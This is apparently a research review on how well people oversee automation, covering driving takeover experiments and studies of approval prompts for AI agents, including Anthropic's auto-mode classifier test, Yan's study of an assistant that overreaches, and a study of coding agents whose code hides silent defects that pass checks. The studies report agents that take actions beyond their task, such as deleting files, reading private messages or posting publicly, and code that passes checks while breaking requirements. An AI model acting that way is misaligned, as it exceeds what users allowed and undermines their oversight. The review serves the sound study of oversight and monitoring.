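Mitchell and colleagues have reasonable grounds for saying that people often oversee agents badly, and some grounds for saying that reliance on AI can weaken skills. They infer that oversight itself causes the decline in skill. To test this, researchers would need to follow overseers for months, compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand, and test both groups without the agent's help.

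Mitchell and colleagues also propose a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signals of human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder. The paper cites no case where anyone has observed the whole loop.

One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The personal accounts they cite in support come from the first few years of use, when people would have adapted least.

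Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who argue that better tools will solve the problem, but they argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) partly supports them. Its new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

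A more radical objection is that well-aligned agents will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make matters worse. But the objection matters even if some oversight remains necessary, because reading each prompt becomes less valuable as bad actions become rarer, and at some point people are right to read fewer prompts.

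### Where the theories disagree

All these accounts predict that people will check a reliable agent less, but they differ on what would make people check more again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that nearly all the evidence on oversight predates agents that work alone for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether it applies to them.

The theories differ most clearly on whether fewer stops should improve review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited supply that every request for approval uses up. If that is right, removing half of an agent's prompts, even at random, should improve review of the rest. Under the value-of-checking rule, a random cut should not affect review, because each remaining prompt is as likely to matter as before. Under that rule, review should improve only if the cut removes the harmless prompts and users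 can tell that it has.

Bainbridge gives a reason to expect the opposite. Operators who handle frequent alarms regularly practise thinking about the process, and those who rarely step in lose that practice. Fewer stops could therefore lead to worse review at the stops that remain, particularly after months. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that when prompts disappear, people have to do the checking at other points, by setting the agent's limits beforehand and examining its results afterwards. An experiment limited to prompts would miss that part of the effect.

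The theories also predict different effects from higher stakes. If people skip prompts because reading them isn't worth the effort, they should read more when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. If they can no longer stay vigilant, a bonus should help little, since Bainbridge's half-hour limit holds even for highly motivated people. A break should help a tired reviewer, but it should not restore a skill that has faded over a year.

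Alerts should help people respond sooner, which would let each person run more agents. But Bainbridge's account suggests that someone who responds at once has had no time to regain an understanding of the task. An alert might therefore lead a person who would have ignored the stop to let the agent continue without reviewing its work. This would look like a success in studies that record only whether people respond, or how fast.

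Mitchell and colleagues suggest hiding known mistakes in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. But Bainbridge thought it unwise to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with the computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their work.

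## Experiments in which cars and aircraft hand back control

Bainbridge expected operators to struggle when they had to take over immediately from automation that normally ran by itself. Researchers have since recreated that situation many times, mostly in driving simulators, where nobody gets hurt if a driver responds late or clumsily.

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits at the wheel of a mock car in front of a projected motorway. The automation drives while she reads or plays a game on a tablet. After several minutes she hears a takeover request, for example because two crashed cars block her lane. The *time budget* is the number of seconds from the request until her car would reach them. In other experiments there is no request, and she has to spot the problem herself. Sensors and cameras record when she looks up, when her hands reach the wheel and when she first steers or brakes.

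A driver's *takeover time* runs from the request to take over, or from the start of the hazard, to her first steering or braking. Many researchers count her as having responded when she turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal through 10% of its travel. Takeover time measures how fast she responded but not how well she drove afterwards, and a driver who never responded has no takeover time.

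### How fast drivers respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers about 76 metres in that time.

Much of the variation in takeover times reflects how long drivers had to respond. The average was 2.25 seconds when a collision was imminent and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues think that people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel. A short takeover time can therefore reflect the danger of the situation rather than the driver's skill.

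What drivers were doing also mattered. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, whereas a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. One likely reason is that moving an arm back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request.

Drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one. They responded about 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, such as a dashboard light, which a driver absorbed in a film can miss. Only a handful of studies made that second comparison.

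Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part in more than one condition. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore includes many responses from people who had just practised. Someone whose car hands back control for the first time in months would probably take longer.

The averages are also too low because they leave out drivers who did not react before the simulated collision. If 95 of 100 drivers take over 2.7 seconds after a request and five go on watching a film, the average takeover time is 2.7 seconds, the same as if all 100 had taken over at that speed. Zhang and colleagues caution against using their results to decide how much time is safe, because crashes come from the extreme cases.

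### Drivers who are in no hurry

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers that were not emergencies. On a simulated motorway at 70 mph, 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and took back control on request under no time pressure. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers who had another task took longer, and their times varied more.

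The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that these drivers received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, so they had every reason to expect one. Even so, at least one driver took almost 26 seconds to take back control, and the figures do not show whether she needed that long or chose to take it.

The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers warned against using data on emergencies to set lead times for ordinary handovers. They advised designers to plan for the whole range of drivers rather than the average. If a car allowed eight seconds because drivers in emergencies need about three, the slowest driver in the experiment would be almost 18 seconds short. She might have hurried if she had known about the limit, but the experiment didn't set one, so we can't be sure.

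### Back in control without looking ahead

Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, tested takeovers on public roads. A second driver in the back seat simulated the automation using a concealed steering wheel and pedals. Thirty drivers each received four requests to take over, each after five or six minutes in which they could do what they liked. Every driver responded and switched off the automation within ten seconds.

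Drivers did less well at looking where they were going, although all of these handoffs were successes if judged by takeover time alone. The request appeared in the instrument panel behind the steering wheel, and in 72% of cases drivers looked there first. In about one case in 20, they switched off the automation without first glancing at the road ahead. As a group, they looked at the road less than they did in ordinary driving for up to 15 seconds after the request, by which time they had been driving by hand for at least five seconds.

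All 30 drivers worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving. No hazard followed the requests, so the missing glances had no consequences. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, cites an experiment that did include an obstacle, and reports that drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering deviated further from their path and came closer in time to a collision. One possible explanation is that drivers' gaze normally guides their hands, and automatic steering breaks that connection.

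*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, published in 2025, suggests that a warning may need to guide the driver's eyes to the hazard, not just alert her to it. Zhang and colleagues found that signals of this kind did not make drivers take over faster, but pointed out that they might still improve how well drivers respond, which takeover time doesn't measure.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

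Pipkorn's drivers could safely ignore the road because the system was responsible for driving until it issued a request to take over. Many cars on sale offer only *assisted driving*, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver is always responsible. Drivers of these cars may get no warning when they need to act.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested a highly reliable system of this kind with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. Their best-known result comes from 76 of those drivers, who each followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a rubbish bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. Given the sample size, the true rate among similar drivers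 could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) examined the videos of these drivers in detail. They reserve the term "silent failure" for malfunctions, whereas this system had a known limitation, but as in a silent failure, the drivers got no signal. The researchers had told the drivers about the limitation beforehand, 60 in classroom training and 16 in writing, and had given objects in the lane as an example of when to step in.

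Drivers could first see the object about 11 seconds before reaching it, as the road went over a crest. The car in front then hid it until it was about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. The typical driver had shown surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object, whether or not they trusted the automation to deal with it.

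Drivers with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, roughly 37 metres away, while those with high trust began 1.1 seconds before, roughly 21 metres away. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and almost half never steered. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the automation to act. They had noticed the object but failed to judge that they had to act themselves.

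Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car, 21 crashed. None of the 26 who reported low trust did, nor did the four in between. But the researchers asked about trust afterwards, and drivers who had crashed may have found it easier to say that they had trusted the car than that they had reacted slowly. The real connection between trust and crashing is probably weaker than it appears from these figures.

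Inattention earlier in the drive may also have contributed, even though the drivers were watching the road at the end. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. They may have needed longer to work out what the object meant because they had not been following the drive.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26%). Some agent software makes the user type "confirm" instead of pressing one key, which similarly engages the hands without ensuring that the user is paying attention.

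Eight of the 30 drivers who met the balloon car hit it, almost the same rate as for the rubbish bag (13 of 46), so it is unlikely that drivers hit the bag just because running over it was more sensible than swerving. The test track is a more plausible explanation, because drivers with a researcher in the back seat may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

### The same obstacle after a warning

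Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza used the same obstacle event in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (2022). Some drivers had a fully automated system, which issued a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach the object. Others had adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance but leaves the steering to the driver. Nobody crashed. Drivers who got the 18-second request generally began to brake first, before they could see the object.

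The takeover request may have worked largely because it made clear that avoiding the object was the driver's job. Drivers with cruise control received no request but also avoided the object. Both groups were already steering when the object appeared, so they had little reason to think the car would steer around it. The drivers who received a request had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel to take over, which made it plain that the car was no longer driving.

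The 28% and zero crash rates come from separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the gap. Still, the cruise-control result weakens the objection about the test track. If drivers had crashed only because the track felt safe, some of those with cruise control should have crashed too.

Pipkorn argues that the timing of requests to take over has made some simulator results look worse than they should. In many simulator studies, the request comes at the same moment as the hazard. Drivers of the automated car then spend their first seconds putting down a phone and finding the wheel, while drivers in the comparison group already have their hands on it. On a test track, Pipkorn asked 17 drivers to take over five or six seconds before roadworks came into view. They drove through about as well as when they drove by hand the whole way, and hit no cones.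 However, they had already practised by driving through the same roadworks by hand.

### Decisions rather than reflexes

These driving experiments rely heavily on quick movements, but Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a task closer to desk work in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a decision, and examined what happened after it failed. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while working with the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

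This result supports Bainbridge and suggests that people lose less awareness if they keep making some of the decisions. But the loss appeared as slower decisions, and speed matters more to the flight crews the researchers had in mind than to someone whose agent has paused.

In *management by consent*, the aviation counterpart of an approval prompt, the automation proposes an action and the pilot has to agree before it goes ahead. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the clearance itself had incompatible goals or the automation carried out a sound clearance inappropriately.

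The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They were worst at noticing when it carried out a clearance inappropriately, and most likely to miss the problem when the automation did more than they expected, which in an AI agent would be overreach. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

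The participants were qualified pilots, and every descent contained a conflict for them to find, whereas most of an agent's prompts contain no problem. On the other hand, the researchers created the conflicts deliberately, and pilots would presumably catch more of the ordinary errors in daily work. Time pressure also made detection worse, and a person at a desk is often under none.

Requiring consent at least has a safe default, because the automation does not act without approval. Under *management by exception*, the automation proceeds unless someone steps in. Cummings and Mitchell's operators, for example, had 30 seconds to veto a weapon. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, examined plans to run air traffic control this way, with aircraft choosing more of their own paths. If a controller does nothing because they are distracted or unsure whether to act, the aircraft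 continues.

### How far the results apply to software agents

Like other studies of prompts, these experiments probably make people look readier to take over than they are in ordinary life, because the drivers are already in their seats and know they are in a study. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), two of whom have contributed to this literature, argued in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that most takeover research bears little resemblance to real automated driving.

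The difference is larger for agents, whose users may be away from their screens. Suppose 95% of people in an experiment answer a prompt within a minute. If agents' users are at their screens for only half of the stops, and no alert reaches them elsewhere, they will answer at most about 48% of prompts within a minute.

Agent users usually have far more time than drivers, however. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of eleven studies that linked having more time with slower but better takeovers, which is a reason to let people answer an agent at their own pace. But those drivers know they are about to control a car at speed, whereas a user may see little to gain from reading a prompt, however long the agent waits.

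We can probably learn more about agents from the test-track crashes than from the takeover times, because slow reflexes were not the only cause of the crashes. Most of the drivers who crashed said that they had realised too late that they needed to act, or had not realised it at all. Extra seconds would mainly have helped the first group. Similarly, the woman booking her trip to Lisbon could notice the Tuesday flight and assume that the agent has a reason for it or will correct it later. More time would help some people in her position.

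A clear stop might help the others, as the takeover request seems to have done, by making it obvious that the agent has finished its part and the next step is theirs. But the prompt could also draw attention away from the problem. Pipkorn's drivers looked at the panel displaying the request before they looked at the road, and a user may likewise read the approval box without looking at the booking behind it.

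The closest road equivalent of an agent's passive stop is a car that has already come to rest, as recent rules require of automated cars when the driver ignores a request to take over. The takeover experiments do not reach that point. Zhang and colleagues included only handovers that followed a request or a critical event, which would exclude a study in which the car pulled over without either and waited. In such a study, a few seconds' difference in response time would matter much less than whether the occupants understood why the car had stopped, and whether they then drove on, called for help or did nothing.

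A delivery robot stuck at a kerb depends even more on someone choosing to respond. Passers-by have no duty to help when it asks, and no stake in the delivery. Takeover times from volunteers already sitting behind a steering wheel cannot show how many people would stop to help.

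## Experiments in which an agent asks permission

A driver who receives a takeover request has to steer or brake, and can do either well or badly, while a person who receives an approval prompt only has to answer yes or no. Researchers can test how well people answer by including an action that a careful person would refuse and counting the refusals. About one person in seven refused in one such experiment from 2026, while people in another that year refused about three bad actions in five.

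### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the larger experiment in August 2026, in the post announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

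Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Allowing for sampling error alone, the rate for similar testers would be between about 12% and 16%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Each command therefore received two verdicts, one from a tester and one from the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

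| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier was right in 800 of the 806 cases where the two disagreed, which are the only cases that show which did better. Chance is extremely unlikely to produce such a split, so only a flaw in the experiment's design would give reason to doubt the result.

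The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only the commands that had already passed a classifier, but the experiment did not include that condition.

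Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%. This fits what Anthropic had called "approval fatigue" in March. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the later group may include a larger share of people who click through prompts quickly.

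Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason for the low total, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some of them may have read the command and misjudged it, and others may not have read it. The vendor recorded only their answers, so there is no way to tell the two groups apart.

### Could a better test reverse the result?

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so by the value-of-checking rule they had little reason to read a prompt carefully. Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment may even be reasonable. Like the drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study, they may also have assumed that nobody would let them do real harm. People whose own files were at risk would probably refuse more often.

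To match the classifier, though, the testers would have had to refuse another 794 of the 910 commands they approved. The artificial setting would therefore have to explain 87% of the approvals to account for the whole gap. It could well have made the gap look larger than it is in ordinary work, but it is less likely to have reversed it.

The choice of commands is a bigger worry. Anthropic decided what counted as dangerous and also built the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the test commands were obvious examples of these, they were easy for the classifier to catch. Anthropic does not list the commands or say how many different ones there were. If the vendor reused 30 commands, the 89% is based on about 30 separate judgements rather than 1,053.

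Many real dangers depend on something only the user knows, such as which of two folders holds the only copy of her thesis. A user who read the prompt could judge such commands better than the classifier, so a different selection of test commands could reverse the result. Most of the classifier's earlier misses on real cases of overreach were related errors, in which it wrongly inferred the user's consent. Outsiders can choose harder cases, as Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a stress test of auto mode. But knowing more helps only users who read the prompt, and most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that should have looked dangerous to anyone who understood them.

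Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test, so it evidently doesn't just block everything, which would have scored 100% here. The testers' rate would be more informative. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then those who refused 5% of the dangerous ones late in a session could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

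Finally, Anthropic sells the product that did better in the test, and it might not have published a result in which the product did worse. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, but it is difficult without the list of commands. Willison, commenting on the post the next day, found it easy to believe that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He asked for independent confirmation of a separate claim in the post, about resistance to prompt injection.

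### When a model passes on only the doubtful actions

Anthropic's experiment compared people with a classifier. In practice, people and classifiers often share the work, and one might expect people to decide better when the classifier leaves them fewer prompts to answer.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this among people who do not work in software. The study was preregistered, meaning that Yan fixed the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data. The 113 participants supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant wanted to

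- call the airport to confirm the flight,
- add $12 travel insurance,
- buy a $25 lounge pass,
- permanently delete an old work timesheet,
- read recent bank transactions,
- read private messages, and
- post publicly that the user was travelling.

One group of 34 answered a prompt for every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had already screened the actions. It allowed eight, all necessary, and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group of 35 wrote standing rules before the day began.

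People who answered every prompt blocked 59.6% of the overreach on average, while those who saw only the ten prompts from the model blocked 53.9%. These figures give no sign that fewer prompts helped. Yan's published comparisons all involve the third group, so none of them formally tests this difference, and with groups of this size it could easily be due to chance.

The model removed eight harmless prompts and kept every prompt about an overreach, so seven of the remaining ten prompts concerned an action to refuse, compared with seven of the original 18. Participants also knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the first group, although this may only be because the model had removed the easy ones.

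A likely explanation is that people weren't tired of prompts to begin with. Fewer prompts help someone who has stopped reading them, and 18 in a session of about 11 minutes may not be enough to make people stop. The first group refused only about 6% of the necessary actions, so they were clearly distinguishing those from overreach. They approved overreach when it looked helpful or harmless. Thirty of the 34 approved the call to the airport, but only seven approved the public post. Removing a prompt about a calendar entry doesn't change whether someone thinks a $12 insurance policy is acceptable.

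Both *Oversight Has a Capacity* and the value-of-checking rule predict that people would review better after such a cut. Yan's result is only weak evidence against either, because if people in a short session are already reading what they approve, their review has little room to improve.

### How "ask me first" became the usual rule

The third group set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each kind, they could let the assistant go ahead, make it ask first, or forbid the action, and no option was preselected. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group that used the model's selection,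 but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Of the 140 rules, 114 (81%) were "ask", 10 allowed a whole category and 16 forbade one. The breadth of the categories explains part of this. A rule that banned or allowed all spending would have applied to both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport. Yan had asked participants about two examples in each category before they wrote any rules. In 66 cases the participant answered the two differently, and 53 of the resulting rules were "ask".

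Some participants avoided a firm rule even when their answers pointed to one. In 22 cases, a participant answered "never" to both examples or "do it automatically" to both, but then set the matching rule only half the time. For private-data actions, 23 of the 35 participants chose to have the assistant ask, and ten chose to forbid them. All the private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so a ban would have blocked nothing legitimate. Participants could not know that when they set the rule, so keeping the decision open was reasonable.

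An "ask" rule postpones the decision, and the participants who wrote these rules decided badly when prompted. Their rules prompted them about 199 overreaching actions, and they approved 133 (67%). The people who saw every prompt approved only 40% of overreaching actions. If the rule-writers had approved at that lower rate, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than that group did. Rules automatically allowed only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

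It isn't clear why they approved so much, and Yan did not ask them for their reasons. Part of the explanation may be that people with the strongest objections could ban a category, which would leave more willing people to answer the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 40% already includes everything the bans blocked. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel that any action they are asked to approve is within the limits they set. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions of a type they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

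The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But after subtracting the time spent writing the rules, any time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. The saving might grow in a longer trial, because people would write the rules once and continue to see fewer prompts.

The participants risked no real money or messages, and an 11-minute session cannot show how they would behave after months. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then added more to the rules group alone because it was small. Without the late recruits, the rules group has 16 people, but the result is similar: it blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that answered every prompt. The late recruits therefore did not create the difference, though its size is quite uncertain in the smaller sample.

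### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

In both of those experiments, a prompt told people when to decide. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, instead gave participants a continuous view of the agent's work and mostly let them choose when to step in. Dark patterns are page designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data, that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern.

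Twenty-two people did eight of sixteen tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The supervision was simulated: they watched a recording of Operator at work, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with the agent. Letting the video play counted as approval, so the default without a response was to continue, as under management by exception in aviation.

In Tang and colleagues' table of results, the share of people who avoided the manipulation was higher under supervision in ten of 16 tasks, stayed at 100% in four and was lower in two. The average across the tasks rose from 72% to about 85%. Their text overstates the result by saying that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 tasks. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so a change in a single task can reflect one or two of them.

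Much of the supervisors' success may be due to the agent. In an earlier phase without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five. On those 11, a supervisor could succeed by leaving it alone. On the other five, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone, but they still failed in nearly half of the cases where they were most needed. Supervisors did worst on a page that made people think they had to register an account. Only 25% avoided the manipulation, compared with 40% of people working alone, and some participants regarded having to register as normal.

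The supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they had not noticed. They also almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation. At other times they tended to accept what it did.

Participants supervising the agent focused on what it was doing. Several looked only at the product it had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants said no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. The difference is small, and part of it may be because the agent avoided some of the manipulations. The comments are better evidence, because a person who never sees the alternatives can't judge whether the agent chose well.

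The display made this harder. It showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight people described switching between the two. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent did what it did. The woman with the Lisbon booking would have a similar difficulty if she watched her agent choose the Tuesday flight. She would see it click on that flight, but she wouldn't see the Sunday flight further down the page or the agent's reason for passing over it.

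### Why 13.6% and 59.6% are so far apart

Yan's participants refused bad actions more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers, a gap of 46 percentage points. One possible reason is the content of the prompt, which another experiment helps to examine. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, but the problem is how the agent made the file.

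Volunteers refused 45% of the malicious requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action. They refused 57% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and 68% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. They refused 76% when a fourth version connected those steps to the likely consequence, though this last increase could be chance. Volunteers took about twice as long to answer the fuller prompts, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 14%.

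| Experiment | People | What they saw | Bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 34 people outside software | A plain sentence with the amount, data or recipient | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | 20 volunteers | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
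| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 volunteers | Action, instruction, history and consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The content of the prompt can therefore change the refusal rate by about 30 percentage points. Yan's prompts were sentences anyone can understand, such as "Read your private messages", whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in a command. But even Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt produced three times as many refusals as Anthropic's, so wording probably does not explain the whole difference. None of the researchers presented the same dangerous action to some people as a command and to others as a plain sentence.

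Session length explains little of the 46-point gap. If all of Anthropic's testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, the gap would have shrunk by only about three points. Length may matter more over a working day, when the same person answers hundreds of prompts.

The participants also differed, but it is hard to say how. Anthropic calls its participants "paid professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption, and does not report whether they could read the commands. If many could not, the low rate is partly due to a lack of knowledge, and experienced programmers would do better. Neither experiment compared people with different levels of skill.

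The participants in the two studies also had different jobs. Yan told participants to make the decisions while the assistant acted. Anthropic's testers were there for a coding study, where permission prompts presumably interrupted their work. This difference may matter as much as who the participants were, but its effect is also untested.

The rarity of bad actions could account for a large part of the gap. Anthropic's testers might answer 50 harmless prompts before a dangerous one. In Yan's simulated day, more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The value-of-checking rule predicts fewer refusals when bad actions are rare. Hossain and colleagues say that future studies should vary how often violations occur, since habit may become the main risk when they are uncommon. A direct test would show the same bad action to two similar groups,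 among five prompts for one group and among 50 for the other.

The two percentages also measure somewhat different things. To refuse one of Anthropic's commands, a tester had to recognise that it was dangerous. A participant in Yan's study could refuse travel insurance because she didn't want any, without noticing that the assistant had exceeded its task. She could also approve the call to the airport for a good reason, and Yan would still count it as overreach that she failed to block. Excluding the airport call, the group that answered every prompt would have blocked about 68%. So neither 59.6% nor 68% is the rate at which people detect an agent's mistakes, and some of the gap between these figures and 13.6% would remain even if the prompts, people and sessions had been the same.

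## Experiments in which an agent stops with work to review

A user who reviews a finished task or plan gets it all at once, with nothing marking the part that needs attention, whereas an approval prompt concerns a single action. In the Lisbon booking, the woman might receive a complete itinerary with flights, a hotel and a price, in which only the arrival date is wrong, and she would have to suspect a problem before she could look for it.

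### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* tested this kind of stop with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each had six short programming tasks, such as adding up members' charges or merging class timetables. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand off. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The code also had to pass automatic checks whose contents participants couldn't see. The researchers told them the checks covered only basic functionality.

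The agent's first attempt was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, it contained a *silent defect*, which violated a written requirement but passed the checks.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and usable results. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. A designer could therefore infer very little from a user's confidence about whether the work was sound.

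The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed nine of 12 in the easiest task and one of 12 in the hardest. Four of the agent's six first attempts were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most users of a good coding agent do. But nobody would use the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

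### Busy but not checking the right thing

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check of the code beyond the required ones. The researchers used prompts, test inputs and recordings to trace how far each review got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
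| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, the code had to add approved charges to a member's total, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code also ignored refunds. A participant might test it with an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20, and the code would correctly give $50. This is a sensible test of a real requirement, but it can't expose the defect. If she instead enters a charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the total should be zero, but the code still gives $50. She then has to realise that this is wrong, correct the code and test it again.

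Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal the problem either. In 29 of the 43 misses, participants did no more than this kind of general checking. One said afterwards that they had run the test cases and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tested that, and found the defect.

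Participants did extra checking in more than nine tasks out of ten but fixed the defect in only four out of ten, so a log of their activity would make review look much more effective than it was.

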